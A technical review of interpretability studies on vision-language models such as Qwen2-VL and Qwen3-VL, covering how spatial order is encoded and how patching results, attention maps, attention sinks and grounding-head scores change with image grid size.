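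A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, Cui and colleagues used activation patching, which inserts internal vectors from a run on one image into a run on another to see whether the answer changes. They exchanged the left and right strips between paired images, chosen so that the colours stayed in place and only the information about order moved. Qwen2-VL-7B then named the square on the wrong side when the exchange was made at the encoder's output or at backbone layers up to about 24 of the 28. Exchanging only the tokens on the squares did not reliably change the answer. The results were similar with realistic backgrounds and with squares on a diagonal.

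The strips are four tokens wide and cross the whole image, so two of them contain 96 of the 144 tokens, while the two squares contain eight. Some of the strips' greater effect may come from replacing twelve times as many tokens. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) found a similar ranking in LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3.5 and Pixtral. Averaged over layers, replacing all visual tokens with those from an image with the two objects swapped flipped 51% to 69% of answers, while replacing only the objects and their strips flipped 5% to 34%. In those models, at least, a good deal of usable position information lies outside the strips.

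Strip width should also scale with the grid. The same three-object layout on a 48 by 48 grid has 8 by 8 tokens per object and strips 16 tokens wide. A patch kept at the original width of four tokens would cover only half the width of each object. Researchers could then easily conclude that strips had lost their causal role at the larger size, when the patch was just too narrow.

### The backup in the language layers

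Cui and colleagues next tested whether the backbone can determine the order of objects without order information from the encoder. They replaced each square's tokens with tokens from an image of a single, centred square of the same colour, and replaced the background tokens with tokens from an empty image. The visual tokens still encoded colour, but no longer encoded which square was on the left. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 60% on squares, 62% on shapes and 43% on objects, compared with 33% for guessing.

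After the encoder's signal was removed, patching the object tokens alone changed the answer, but only in backbone layers 11 to 20. Those layers had evidently produced their own order signal and stored it in the object tokens. Normally the encoder's stronger signal masks this one, which is why object patching had seemed to have so little effect before the ablation.

The layers differ considerably between models, even on grids of similar size:

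| Model | Strip patching changes the answer | Backbone's own order signal | Order reaches the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 28 layers | Encoder output to about layer 24 | Layers 11–20 | Layers 20–22 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, 36 layers | From layer 1 | Layers 12–23 | Layers 22–25 |
| Pixtral-12B | Layers 8–17 | Layers 8–17 | In late layers |

In Qwen3-VL, patching only the encoder's main output had no effect. The backbone probably doesn't create the order signal, because its own signal appears only at layer 12, long after strip patching starts to work. Cui and colleagues attribute the delay to DeepStack. Patching only the input to Qwen3-VL's backbone would miss most of what the encoder contributes.

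Pixtral seems to depend on its backbone for order, since strip patching works only in the layers where the backup operates. Its accuracy was only 55% on squares, but 90% on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. The synthetic images were only 240 pixels wide for Pixtral, and the questions about photographs offered two answers, so either the small canvas or the question format might explain the gap. Pixtral also accepts images of different sizes, so repeating the test on a larger canvas would show whether its encoder really provides so little information about order.

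The backup signal may well change on a larger grid. The ablation removes order from the content of the visual tokens, so the backbone has to recover it from their rotary positions and sequence, both of which depend on the grid. In Qwen2-VL, vertical arrangements gave a stronger order signal in these layers than horizontal ones, which is consistent with M-RoPE applying much larger rotations to height than to width.

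### Order and absolute position

To separate an object's order in a row from its absolute position in the image, Cui and colleagues shifted a row of three squares left in one set of images and right in another, so that the last square of one row occupied the same place as the first square of the other. A probe trained on both sets identified the order of more than 99% of object tokens in the middle layers of Qwen2-VL's encoder, which it could not have done from location alone. A probe trained on one set and tested on the other scored only 33% to 60% from layer 5 onwards. The encoder therefore represents both order and absolute position, and patching showed that both influence the answer. The backbone's backup signal carried almost only order information.

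Object order should survive a change in image size better than absolute position, because the first of three objects is still first. The encoder could measure absolute position in patches or as a share of the image, and a single grid can't distinguish the two. On a 12 by 12 grid, column 4 is a third of the way across, but on a 48 by 48 grid, a third of the way across is column 16, which is beyond the right edge of the smaller grid. A probe trained on small images should therefore give wrong positions on large ones if the encoder counts patches, but should transfer if it uses a share of the image. Testing one probe on both grids would show which is true, but Cui and colleagues used one grid for each model in their causal experiments and did not vary the size of the synthetic objects.

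Cui and colleagues also added the probes' directions to every visual token in COCO photographs that Qwen2-VL-2B had got wrong, which strengthened any order signal already there. At one fixed strength, this corrected 42.6% of the failures, compared with 13.1% for random directions. A probe trained on the joined photographs corrected 48.1% of the left-right failures, about the same as a probe trained on COCO itself (47.2%). COCO photographs come in many sizes and shapes, so the direction for "left" is probably not specific to one token grid. But the photographs also differed in content, and Cui and colleagues did not break the results down by grid.

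### From the image to the words

The model prepares its answer at the last token of the prompt, so patching that token shows which layers carry spatial order there. Suppose the original image has red, green and blue squares in a row, and the correct answer is red, the first square. In a second image, the correct answer is black, the third square. Cui and colleagues copied the last token's vector from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. When they did this at layers 0 to 19 of Qwen2-VL-7B, the model still answered red. At layers 20 to 22 it answered blue, the *third* square of the original image, so the copied vector specified a place in the order but not yet a colour. At layers 23 to 27 it answered black. The same sequence appeared in every model, although the middle phase came at layers 18 to 21 in Qwen2-VL-2B.

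Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, looked at the words of the question instead. They ran models on COCO photographs and their mirror images, asking questions such as whether the dog is to the left or right of the cat, and swapped internal vectors between the two runs. Swapping the vectors for the visual tokens changed the answer in early layers but had less effect in later layers, while swapping those for the text tokens became more effective with depth. Swapping only the vectors for the two object words changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers.

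They concluded that these words temporarily hold the objects' locations, and called the part of the vector responsible a spatial ID. To extract one, they placed an object at each of 16 positions, recorded the vector for its name, subtracted the average over all positions, and then averaged over many objects:

ID(i, j) = average over objects of [vector with the object at (i, j) − mean vector for that object].

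Adding the ID for one side and subtracting the ID for the other reversed a median of about 64% of answers across 11 models, while random vectors of the same length reversed about 30%. These additions were five times the length of the word's own vector. Such a strong intervention may explain why random vectors reversed so many answers, but the difference between the two is still large.

This experiment changed image size as a side effect. Kang and colleagues extracted the IDs from synthetic images 896 pixels wide, which give Qwen2.5-VL a 32 by 32 grid under the default limits, and tested them on COCO photographs, which are mostly smaller. For instance, a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels gives 17 rows and 23 columns. The IDs still moved answers in the right direction, so the difference between "left" and "right" in the model's representation of an object's name seems to persist after a moderate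 change of grid. An appendix section headed "Varying Image Sizes" varies the size of the objects, from 80 to 176 pixels, rather than the size of the images. Positions still formed clear clusters, and the spatial axes explained at least about half of the variation between IDs. Neither experiment shows whether the same band of layers carries spatial information at different image sizes.

Kang and colleagues also offer a simplified derivation of where IDs come from. If the word "cup" attends almost entirely to the cup's patch at position p, and ψ(p) is the part of that patch's vector that encodes position, then

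ID(p) ≈ M(ψ(p) − average of ψ over all positions),

where M is a fixed matrix determined by the model's weights. On this account, an ID depends on image size exactly as much as ψ does, which leads back to the question of whether the encoder measures position in patches or as a share of the image. The assumption about attention is probably too strong, since Cui and colleagues could not reliably change answers by patching object tokens alone.

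The two studies' results also seem to conflict on when visual tokens stop mattering. Patching them had an effect until about layer 24 in Cui and colleagues' study, but the effect had faded by the middle layers in Kang and colleagues' study. This is probably because the questions differed. "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" names both objects, so the backbone can gather their locations in the tokens for those words and finish the comparison in the text tokens. When a question asks for the colour of an unnamed square, the model has to return to the visual tokens for the colour after identifying the square. Changing the question along with the image size could therefore make this difference look like an effect of size.

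Song and colleagues found the same progression in their three models, from visual tokens to the names of the objects to the last token. When they replaced the image with a written description of the scene, the effective patches still moved from the description to the objects' names in the question and then to the last token. The later steps may therefore be part of how the language model generally answers such questions, which would make them less likely to depend on the number of visual tokens. Song and colleagues did not patch any Qwen vision-language models.

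### Choosing a layer to locate objects

Some researchers look for the layer whose attention best identifies the relevant part of an image, so that they can crop to it. *HiDe* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes attention from the meaningful words in a question, cuts out the regions that this attention highlights, and gives the model a compact image of those regions alongside the original. It uses layer 15 in both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. On V*Bench, a set of 191 questions about small details in large images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 79.1% without the method and 92.1% with it. The score was 85.3% using layer 14, 91.1% using layer 16 and 88.0% using layer 17.

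They also ran HiDe with at most 512 visual tokens per image, down from 16,384. The model's own score dropped to 59.7%, and HiDe raised it to 73.3%, a gain of 13.6 points compared with 13.0 at the higher limit. Liu and colleagues say they fixed their settings after the V*Bench tests, so they presumably used layer 15 both times, but they did not compare layers under the lower limit. At the higher limit, layer 17 still gave a gain of 8.9 points, so a method can keep most of its benefit with a slightly wrong layer. Layer 15 is probably still useful on a much smaller grid, but these tests don't establish whether it is still the best.

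A single best layer may not exist even at one size. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Cropping*, choose a layer separately for each question. They measure a head's attention to the visual tokens with the question present and again without it, keep only the increases, and compute

score = ‖max(attention with question − attention without question, 0)‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all visual tokens. They average this over the highest-scoring heads in each layer and select the layer with the highest result. For simple questions about whether an object is present, the scores peaked sharply in the middle layers. For questions that required reasoning, the peak was broader and the later layers scored higher. Shrinking an image can turn an easy question into a hard one by blurring the object, so the chosen layer could move for that reason alone.

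The score also depends directly on the grid. Suppose the question makes one layer add 0.5 of its attention evenly over the object and another add 0.2 to a single token. With four tokens on the object, the first layer scores 0.25 and the second 0.2. With 64 tokens, the first scores 0.0625 and the second still scores 0.2, so the method picks the second layer, although each layer adds the same total attention to the same places as before. A fair comparison across sizes would first add up the attention within equal areas of the picture.

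### Why similarity and patching can disagree

*Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026) mainly studies accuracy at different sizes, but it also compares the internal vectors of Qwen2-VL-2B layer by layer. The text describes the inputs as the same content at different places on a background, while the figure's caption describes a padded image and an upscaled one. In the encoder, the vectors for the two inputs became more similar with depth but remained distinguishable by position. In the backbone, the paper reports that text dominated the early and middle layers and differences due to location emerged only in the late ones. This seems to contradict the patching results, in which the visual tokens carry usable position from the first backbone layers.

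Their measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). For two sets of vectors, arranged as matrices X and Y with matching rows and with the average of each column subtracted, the common linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is again the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 when the rows of X resemble one another in the same pattern as the rows of Y, and 0 when the two sets are unrelated.

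CKA can be high even when the vectors have changed in a way that matters. Suppose one coordinate of every vector encodes left and right, and its sign is reversed in the second run. A later layer would treat left as right, but CKA would be exactly 1, because reversing a coordinate in every row doesn't change how similar the rows are to one another. CKA can also be high when a small signal changes. If position accounts for 1% of the variance and changes completely while the other 99% stays the same, CKA can still be 0.9999. Patching would detect either change if the model uses the changed information to answer.

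CKA can also be low simply because the rows being compared don't match. Pairing tokens by number doesn't match them correctly when the grids differ in size or when one image is padded and the other upscaled. Schild and de Melo do not say which tokens they compared or how they matched them, so it is hard to tell whether mismatched rows affected their result.

The two sets of findings may be compatible. If the comparison mostly reflects text tokens, location should make little difference to it until the backbone has moved location information out of the visual tokens. Cui and colleagues found that order reaches the last token of the same model, Qwen2-VL-2B, at layers 18 to 21 of 28, which is also late. Patching can also miss a signal when another part of the model supplies the same information, as the backup signal shows.

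### What a larger grid could change

None of Cui et al., Kang et al., Schild and de Melo, or Liu et al. (HiDe) repeated a layer analysis on the same images at several grid sizes. Expectations for larger grids therefore rest on how the models are built and on the few results that happened to span different sizes.

The overall order of processing in the backbone is the most likely to stay the same across image sizes. Visual tokens come before the question, and information can only move forward through the tokens and upward through the layers, so position information that starts on the visual tokens must reach the last token at some later layer, whatever the grid. The exact layers may still differ. Qwen2-VL's 2B and 7B models both have 28 layers and received the same grid, yet order information reached the last token about two layers earlier in the 2B model. A similar shift between image sizes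 would make an intervention at a single layer fail, even if the model solved the task in the same way.

The encoder's contribution is harder to predict. If its position signal becomes weaker or less familiar on a large grid, the backbone might rely more on its own position signal. Patching object tokens in layers 11 to 20 of Qwen2-VL-7B would then start to change answers even without ablation. A researcher who saw this at 48 by 48 tokens might wrongly conclude that a new spatial mechanism had appeared in the middle layers, even though the backup already existed at 12 by 12.

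## Why attention and attribution maps look different at different sizes

Many studies use attribution maps with one value per visual token, and most ways of drawing or summarising these maps depend on the number of tokens. A larger copy of a photograph can therefore produce a map that looks sharper or fainter, even when the model attends to the same objects in the same proportions.

### From attention weights to a map

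The simplest attention map shows one head's attention weights from a single text token, such as the last token of the question, to every visual token. A 12 by 12 grid of visual tokens gives 144 weights. The researcher arranges these in rows and columns, stretches them over the photograph by smooth interpolation, and colours them on a scale from the lowest weight to the highest.

These models have hundreds of attention heads, sometimes more than a thousand, and researchers combine them in different ways, which can change the resulting map. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) averages the heads in each layer and adds up the layers for its plain attention map. *Self-Improving Small Object Grounding in LVLMs* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) keeps all layers and heads separate and records the weights while the model writes each coordinate of a box. In examples from *Retrieval Heads Meet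 Vision* (2026), a map averaged over all heads highlighted the right object, but the highlight largely disappeared when the average left out twenty heads.

A map on the large grid looks more precise than one on the small grid even if the head is no more selective, because one bright token covers a forty-eighth of the picture's width instead of a twelfth. Noise filters can have a bigger effect. Wahba and colleagues replace each value in a head's map with the median of the 3 by 3 tokens around it, which removes isolated spikes. In the running example, the object covers 2 by 2 tokens in the smallest copy of the photograph. At most four of the nine tokens in any 3 by 3 neighbourhood there are bright, so the filter would erase a uniformly bright object completely. It would keep 12 of the object's 16 tokens in the middle copy and 60 of 64 in the largest. A filter that covers a fixed share of the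 picture would avoid this.

### What softmax does when tokens are added

A head turns its scores into weights with the softmax function,

weightⱼ = exp(scoreⱼ) / Σₖ exp(scoreₖ),

so every token competes with all the others. Suppose that one target token scores 5 above each of the other 143 visual tokens, and ignore the text for now. Since exp(5) is about 148.4, the target receives 148.4 / (148.4 + 143), or 51% of the attention. The next table enlarges this input to four times its width in two ways.

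| Input | Visual tokens | Target tokens | Region mass | Attention per target token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 144 | 1 | 51% | 51% |
| Upscaled | 2,304 | 16 | 51% | 3.2% |
| Padded | 2,304 | 1 | 6% | 6% |

Region mass, the total attention on the target, depends only on the score gap g and the region's share f of the visual tokens:

region mass = f·exp(g) / (f·exp(g) + 1 − f).

Upscaling leaves f, the target's share of the tokens, at 1/144, while padding cuts it to 1/2,304, so only padding dilutes attention in this example. To keep 51% of the attention after padding, the target would need to score about 7.8 above the other tokens instead of 5.

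Real attention differs from this example. Some of the sixteen smaller tokens may score lower than the original one because they show only plain glaze. If four still score 5 above the background and the other twelve score the same as the background, region mass falls to 21%. Blank tokens may also score lower than ordinary background. If each scores 2 lower, the target keeps 25% of the attention after padding instead of 6%. Resizing can also change the scores by changing the rotary positions and the encoder's features.

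Text tokens complicate the comparison further. Suppose they add 400 to the sum of exponentials, and so receive 58% of the attention in the original. The target then receives 21% of all attention in the original, 47% after upscaling and 5% after padding. The target's share more than doubles after upscaling only because the image has more tokens relative to the text. Dividing by the total attention on the image restores the earlier figures of 51%, 51% and 6%.

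Schild and de Melo show dilution in attention maps from Qwen2-VL-2B, where attention spread from the original picture to the blank area around it. They chose images that the model got wrong only after a transformation, so the maps don't show how common dilution is or whether it caused the errors. Across their models, padding in one direction reduced accuracy more than padding in both directions, although it added fewer tokens. This suggests that dilution was not the main cause of the drop in accuracy.

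### Summaries that depend on the token count

Studies usually reduce a map to one number before comparing heads or images. Several of the commonly used numbers change when the image is upscaled, even if the pattern in the map doesn't. The figures below come from the original and upscaled inputs above and exclude text.

| Summary | 144 tokens | 2,304 tokens | Size-fair version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention per target token | 51% | 3.2% | Multiple of uniform attention: 73 at both sizes |
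| Entropy | 3.13 (maximum 4.97) | 5.90 (maximum 7.74) | Maximum minus entropy: 1.84 at both sizes |
| Tokens above 5% of attention | 1 | 0 | Share of tokens above 50 times uniform: 0.7% at both sizes |
| Area of the top 10 tokens | 6.9% of the image | 0.4% of the image | Top 7% of the image's area |

Uniform attention is the weight each token would receive if all received the same, 1/n for n tokens. Entropy measures how widely a map spreads:

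H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is each token's share of the attention on the image. Its maximum is ln n, so it is tempting to correct for size by dividing by ln n. That does not work here, because the ratio rises from 0.63 to 0.76. Splitting every token into sixteen equal parts adds ln 16, or 2.77, to both the entropy and its maximum, so the *difference* between them is what stays the same.

Yang and colleagues use attention entropy in two places without correcting for the number of image tokens, which could bias their selection of attention heads. They sample ten responses from Qwen2.5-VL-7B for each small object and choose the box with the most concentrated attention in selected heads. All the boxes for one image share a grid, so the number of tokens doesn't affect this choice. But they select those heads by comparing average entropy between accurate and inaccurate boxes across many images. If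 the images with inaccurate boxes had 50% more tokens, their entropy could be about 0.4 higher for that reason alone.

Padding needs a different correction because it lowers the target's region mass to 6% but raises its attention from 73 to 139 times uniform, as the uniform share falls by a larger factor. It is clearer to report the attention on the blank area separately and then calculate the target's share among the picture's own tokens. That share is still 51%.

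### Attention sinks

Real maps also contain attention sinks, tokens that draw a large share of attention whatever the question. Language models have them among their text tokens, and some vision-language models also have them among their visual tokens. *SAGE* (2026) illustrates this with three prompts for the same image. In early and final layers, attention concentrated on nearly the same regions for all three prompts, while in middle layers it followed the prompt.

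*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) examined ten models on V*Bench. It counted a visual token as a sink if the token lay outside the object the question was about and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. In the layer where sinks were strongest, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 3.9 sinks per image. These received 66% of the attention on the image, compared with 12% in Qwen3-VL-2B.

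The share of attention that sinks receive seems to depend more on the language backbone than on the encoder. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder, but sinks received 2% of image attention with the first model's Qwen2.5 backbone and 24% with the second's Qwen3 backbone. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) also supports this, since the encoder's own sink tokens received little attention in the backbones it examined. Qwen2.5-VL may therefore have weaker sinks than Qwen3-VL, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it.

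They traced the sinks to the key vectors that heads compare with each query. A visual sink's key points in almost the same direction as the key of the text token that draws the most attention. In four models with strong sinks and full attention, eight random visual tokens drew 91% to 97% of the attention on the image when given that text token's key. With random keys of the same length, they drew at most 9%.

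To remove a sink, they reduced its key's component along the text-sink direction û to the median over all visual tokens:

k ← k − (k·û − median(k·û)) û.

Removing the attention sinks in Qwen3-VL-8B cut the largest share of image attention on any single token from 25% to 4%. The most-attended image token had never been on the object before the edit, and afterwards it was on the object in 47% of images. The attention that the sinks had held went back to the text, so the edit changed which visual token ranked highest without increasing attention to the object. Accuracy stayed at 73%, and 99% of answers were unchanged. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the same edit lowered accuracy from 68% to 61%.

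Sinks can also make an object seem to vanish from a larger map. Suppose a single-token sink holds 25% of image attention at both sizes and the object holds 10%. If the colour scale runs from zero to the largest value, an object that covers one token appears at 40% of full brightness. If the object covers sixteen tokens in the larger image and its attention is spread evenly, each token appears at 2.5%, which is barely visible.

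There is little evidence on how sinks respond to image size. Zhang and colleagues report matching results on V*Bench and on HR-Bench, a benchmark of 4K and 8K images, so the sinks occur on more than one benchmark. But the two benchmarks contain different photographs, so the results don't show whether the sinks in a given photograph increase in number or move when it is enlarged.

The definition of a sink would also distort a comparison with small images. On a 12 by 12 grid, the threshold of 100 times uniform attention is 69% of image attention, so at most one token can qualify. A token with 25% of image attention has 36 times uniform attention on that grid and 576 times on a 48 by 48 grid, so it would count as a sink only on the larger one. The direction of the key is a better criterion because it does not depend directly on the number of tokens. However, the removal method skips any layer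 in which more than 2% of visual tokens look like sinks. Three tokens exceed that limit on the small grid, so the published settings could leave sinks in a small image's map.

Zhang and colleagues changed image size in Google's Gemma-4, most of whose layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. With large images, the text sink fell outside the question's window, and visual tokens acted as sinks instead. When they shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted in the window, attention on the strongest visual token fell by at least two thirds. Qwen3-VL's backbone uses full attention, so this cause does not apply, although the sparse attention in Qwen4-35B-A3B might have a similar effect.

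### Gradient and perturbation maps

An attention weight shows how much a head reads from a token, not how much the answer depends on it. Gradient methods estimate that dependence by calculating how much an answer word's score would change if one internal number changed slightly. Some maps show the gradient for each attention weight, and others show the gradient multiplied by the weight.

Maps of plain gradients and maps of gradients multiplied by attention respond differently to upscaling. A head's output is the sum of the tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. The gradient for one weight therefore depends on that token's value vector but not directly on the weight. If sixteen tokens with the same value vector replace one, each keeps the original gradient but has a sixteenth of the weight, so the product of the two is also a sixteenth as large. A fair comparison across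 image sizes should therefore average plain gradients over an area and sum gradients multiplied by attention.

Plain gradients are also less likely to highlight sinks. Zhang and colleagues found that sinks have small value vectors. In the four models they edited successfully, sinks received 29% to 77% of image attention at the strongest layer but contributed only 3% to 16% of the attention output's magnitude.

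Perturbation methods remove part of the input and measure the change in the answer. How much they remove is crucial. A single token covers much less of the object in the largest copy of the running example than in the smallest, so its neighbours can supply most of the missing information. A formula from Wahba and colleagues for blocking a head's attention to a set of tokens R shows another reason why single-token effects shrink:

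drop in word score ≈ Σ Aⱼ(Gⱼ − Ḡ) / (1 − Σ Aⱼ),

where both sums run over the tokens in R, Aⱼ is a token's attention weight, Gⱼ is the gradient for that weight, and Ḡ is the attention-weighted average gradient. The denominator accounts for the remaining tokens taking over the blocked attention. In the softmax example, blocking the target in the original gives 0.51 / 0.49, or 1.04 times the gradient difference. Blocking one of the sixteen target tokens after upscaling gives 0.033 times the same difference, an effect about 32 times smaller. Blocking all sixteen gives 1.04 again.

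A fair comparison therefore removes the same area of the picture at each size, such as one token on the 12 by 12 grid and a 4 by 4 block on the 48 by 48 grid. Researchers can also cover an area of pixels before encoding, but that is a different intervention because the encoder has not yet spread information from those pixels to other tokens. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the key and value vectors of a head's visual tokens with averages rather than zeros, which could put the model in a state that does not occur in normal use. In a study of image size, those averages should come from images with the same grid, or the replacement will carry information about another size.

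Whole maps are easier to compare on a common coarse grid. Summing each 4 by 4 block turns a 48 by 48 attention map into a 12 by 12 map. A 35 by 35 map doesn't divide evenly, so when a token overlaps several cells, its attention has to be split between them. Stretching a 12 by 12 map to 48 by 48 would repeat or blend values without adding detail, and would multiply the total attention by about sixteen unless the values were rescaled. Sinks should be removed before the maps are summed, because a sink on one small token would otherwise dominate the total for a whole coarse cell.

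### Do the maps show what the answer depends on?

A map is faithful if the regions it highlights are the ones the answer depends on. *AnswerMap* (2026) tests this in two ways, mainly on Qwen3-VL-4B. The agreement test has the model point at an object and checks whether the map is high at that point. The score, AUC, is the probability that the map ranks the cell at that point above a random one, so 0.5 is chance. The deletion test pools each map to an 8 by 8 grid, turns the eight highest cells grey in the image and counts how many correct answers change. Its questions come from TextVQA and are about writing in photographs.

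The paper also proposes its own map, made by cutting the image into eight rows and eight columns, showing the model each strip separately, and asking whether the object is there. Each cell's value is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability of "yes" for its column.

| Map | Agreement (AUC) | Correct answers changed by deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Strip questions | 0.824 | 53.4% |
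| Covering one of 64 cells at a time | 0.649 | 48.8% |
| Gradient-weighted attention through all layers | 0.656 | 36.8% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% |

Raw attention did worse than chance on agreement, which the paper attributes to sinks. It still beat random deletion, so the map was of some use. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the best attention layer scored 0.634 on agreement. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that removing sinks first would improve the map. They used attention maps to choose a region for Qwen3-VL-8B to process again, and the chosen crop missed the object 78% of the time with the raw map but 10% after they removed the sinks.

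Wahba and colleagues tested maps for individual words in captions. They replaced growing fractions of the image with the dataset's average colour, starting with the highest-ranked areas, and measured how much the word's log-probability fell. Their own map selects attention heads by the estimated effect of blocking their attention to the image, then combines the selected heads' gradients. For Qwen3-VL-8B on the PASCAL VOC photographs, the area under the curve of log-probability drops was 1.99 for this map and 1.19 for plain attention.

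Their comparison of heads also shows why a map that looks right may not be faithful. Averaged over six models, maps from the heads with the most attention on the named object located it no better than maps from random heads, with an overlap score of 16.7 compared with 17.5. Heads whose gradients were most concentrated on the object located it best, scoring 41.3, compared with 36.7 for heads chosen by estimated effect. Yet deleting the regions highlighted by the gradient-chosen heads did slightly less damage than deleting those highlighted by the effect-chosen heads, 2.07 compared with 2.19. The gradient measure corrects for the object's size by dividing its share of the gradient by its share of the visual tokens.

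Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with ten models, including Qwen2-VL-2B and 7B. They switched off many combinations of attention heads and used linear regression to estimate how much each head contributed to naming the main object. Heads that attended more to the image did not necessarily contribute more, and many tokens that received high attention were unnecessary for the answer.

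Sharp maps are also a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) pooled 3,090 examples from LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. It found almost no correlation between correctness and either of its two measures of attention structure (0.001 for the first and −0.012 for the second, spatial entropy). The models produce different numbers of visual tokens, so any measure not corrected for this would add noise and could hide a weak relationship. But in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026), which covers the same three model families, a classifier trained on eleven attention features predicted correctness with only 52% to 55% accuracy. A deeper classifier for one architecture did better, with an AUROC of 0.725, where 0.5 is chance.

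Yang and colleagues found a much stronger relationship for bounding boxes. A small network trained on attention maps predicted how well a box would overlap a small object, with a correlation above 0.67. Its input kept all the heads separate and came from the steps when the model was writing coordinates, when attention to the wrong place should lead directly to a wrong answer. In other tasks, the model can attend to the right region and still misread it. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that deep layers often focus on the right evidence even when the answer is wrong.

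Attention can nevertheless be necessary for an answer without predicting whether the answer is correct. Mann and colleagues found that masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 points. The effect was much larger in *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), whose model has a component trained to find relevant regions. Masking the regions the component attended to cut accuracy on V*Bench from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions cut it to 77.7%. This suggests that the component's attention is faithful, but it is little evidence about the ordinary attention heads in Qwen models.

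Only *AnswerMap* includes a direct check across image sizes. It normally shows the strips at 512 pixels on the image's long side, while the model points and answers at 1,024. On 300 examples, the strip questions scored an AUC of 0.801 at 512 pixels and 0.807 at 1,024. The method divides the image in pixel space and uses only the model's answers, so its map has 8 by 8 cells at either size. The grid for attention maps does change with image size. For a square image, Qwen3-VL's grid grows from 16 by 16 tokens at 512 pixels to 32 by 32 at 1,024. The check did not include attention.

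## Whether the same heads locate objects at every size

Qwen3-VL-8B's language backbone has 1,152 attention heads, and only a small fraction of them attend to the object that a question mentions. To find these grounding heads, researchers run the model on example images, score every head and keep those with the highest scores. The resulting list comes from one set of images at whatever sizes they happened to have, but later work tends to treat it as a fixed property of the model. The list could change with image size either because the heads function differently on a larger grid or because the same heads function the same way but receive different scores.

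### Localization heads

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, looked for grounding heads in ten models, including LLaVA-1.5 and early versions of InternVL and DeepSeek-VL but no Qwen model. They gave each model a photograph and a phrase, then read each head's attention from the last token of the phrase. Their first criterion is the total attention on the image,

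S = Σᵢ aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the weight on visual token i. They averaged S over 1,000 examples from RefCOCO and dropped every head below a threshold, which they set at the sharpest bend in the curve of sorted scores. For LLaVA-1.5-7B the threshold was 0.24.

The second criterion favours attention that forms one compact patch. It marks each visual token whose weight is above the map's average and joins marked tokens that touch, including at corners, into clusters. The spatial entropy of the map is then

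H = −Σₙ Pₙ log Pₙ,

where Pₙ is the number of tokens in cluster n divided by the number of marked tokens. A map with a single cluster has an entropy of zero. In each example, the ten remaining heads with the lowest entropy get one vote, and the heads with the most votes over the 1,000 examples are the localization heads.

In LLaVA-1.5-13B, three attention heads are enough to draw a box around an object. The combined maps of the top three heads located 87.2% of objects on the RefCOCO validation set. Choosing different heads for each image located only 67.4%, because a head's map can show a compact patch on the wrong object. On RefCOCOg, a related benchmark with longer phrases, the three heads scored 84.3%, while the coordinates the model wrote in its answers scored 5.3%, so the heads can locate an object even when the model's answer is wrong.

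The top three heads stayed the same when Kang and colleagues changed the threshold or the number of votes per example. They did not test different image sizes, which affect both criteria. Suppose a head puts 10% of its attention on an image of 12 by 12 tokens and 90% on the text. If the image is upscaled to 48 by 48 tokens and every attention score stays the same, the image has sixteen times as many tokens and receives 64% of the attention. This head would fall below a fixed threshold of 0.24 at the small size and exceed it at the large one.

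Spatial entropy can also change with image size because of attention sinks. An attention map with two clusters, a sink of one token and an object of four, has an entropy of 0.50. In the largest copy of the running example, the object covers 64 tokens. If the sink still covers one, the entropy drops to 0.08, and the head looks far more focused even though it divides its attention between sink and object exactly as before. A head that attended *only* to a sink would have an entropy of zero at either size, and neither criterion checks where the object is.

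### The region-sum score

*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* does use the object's true location. It asks the model to write a bounding box for a phrase and scores each head by

score = average over examples of (1/|Q|) Σ_{t∈Q} Σ_{j∈K} a(t, j).

Q is the set of text tokens whose attention is included in the score, K is the set of visual tokens that overlap the correct box, and a(t, j) is the head's attention from text token t to visual token j. The inner sum is the region mass. In the preferred version, Q contains the answer tokens that the model generates. The study calls the highest-scoring heads visual retrieval heads.

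The study compared eight versions of the score by masking the heads each version selected. The choice of Q made the most difference, although not in every model. In Qwen3-VL-8B, masking the top 20 heads chosen from answer tokens cut accuracy on RefCOCO from 91.3% to 20.4%, while masking the top 20 chosen from prompt tokens cut it to 51.1%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, masking either set lowered accuracy by the same amount.

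K depends on the token grid, because it includes every token that overlaps the box, however slightly. For example, an object 40 pixels wide and high might start 20 pixels from the top and left edges of an image in Qwen2.5-VL. It spans pixels 20 to 60 and touches three tokens in each direction, so the region that counts as the object is 84 pixels a side. Enlarging the image to four times its width and height moves the object to pixels 80 to 240, where it touches seven tokens in each direction. Those seven tokens cover 196 pixels of the enlarged image, or 49 pixels of the original, so the region has lost two thirds of its area relative to the object.

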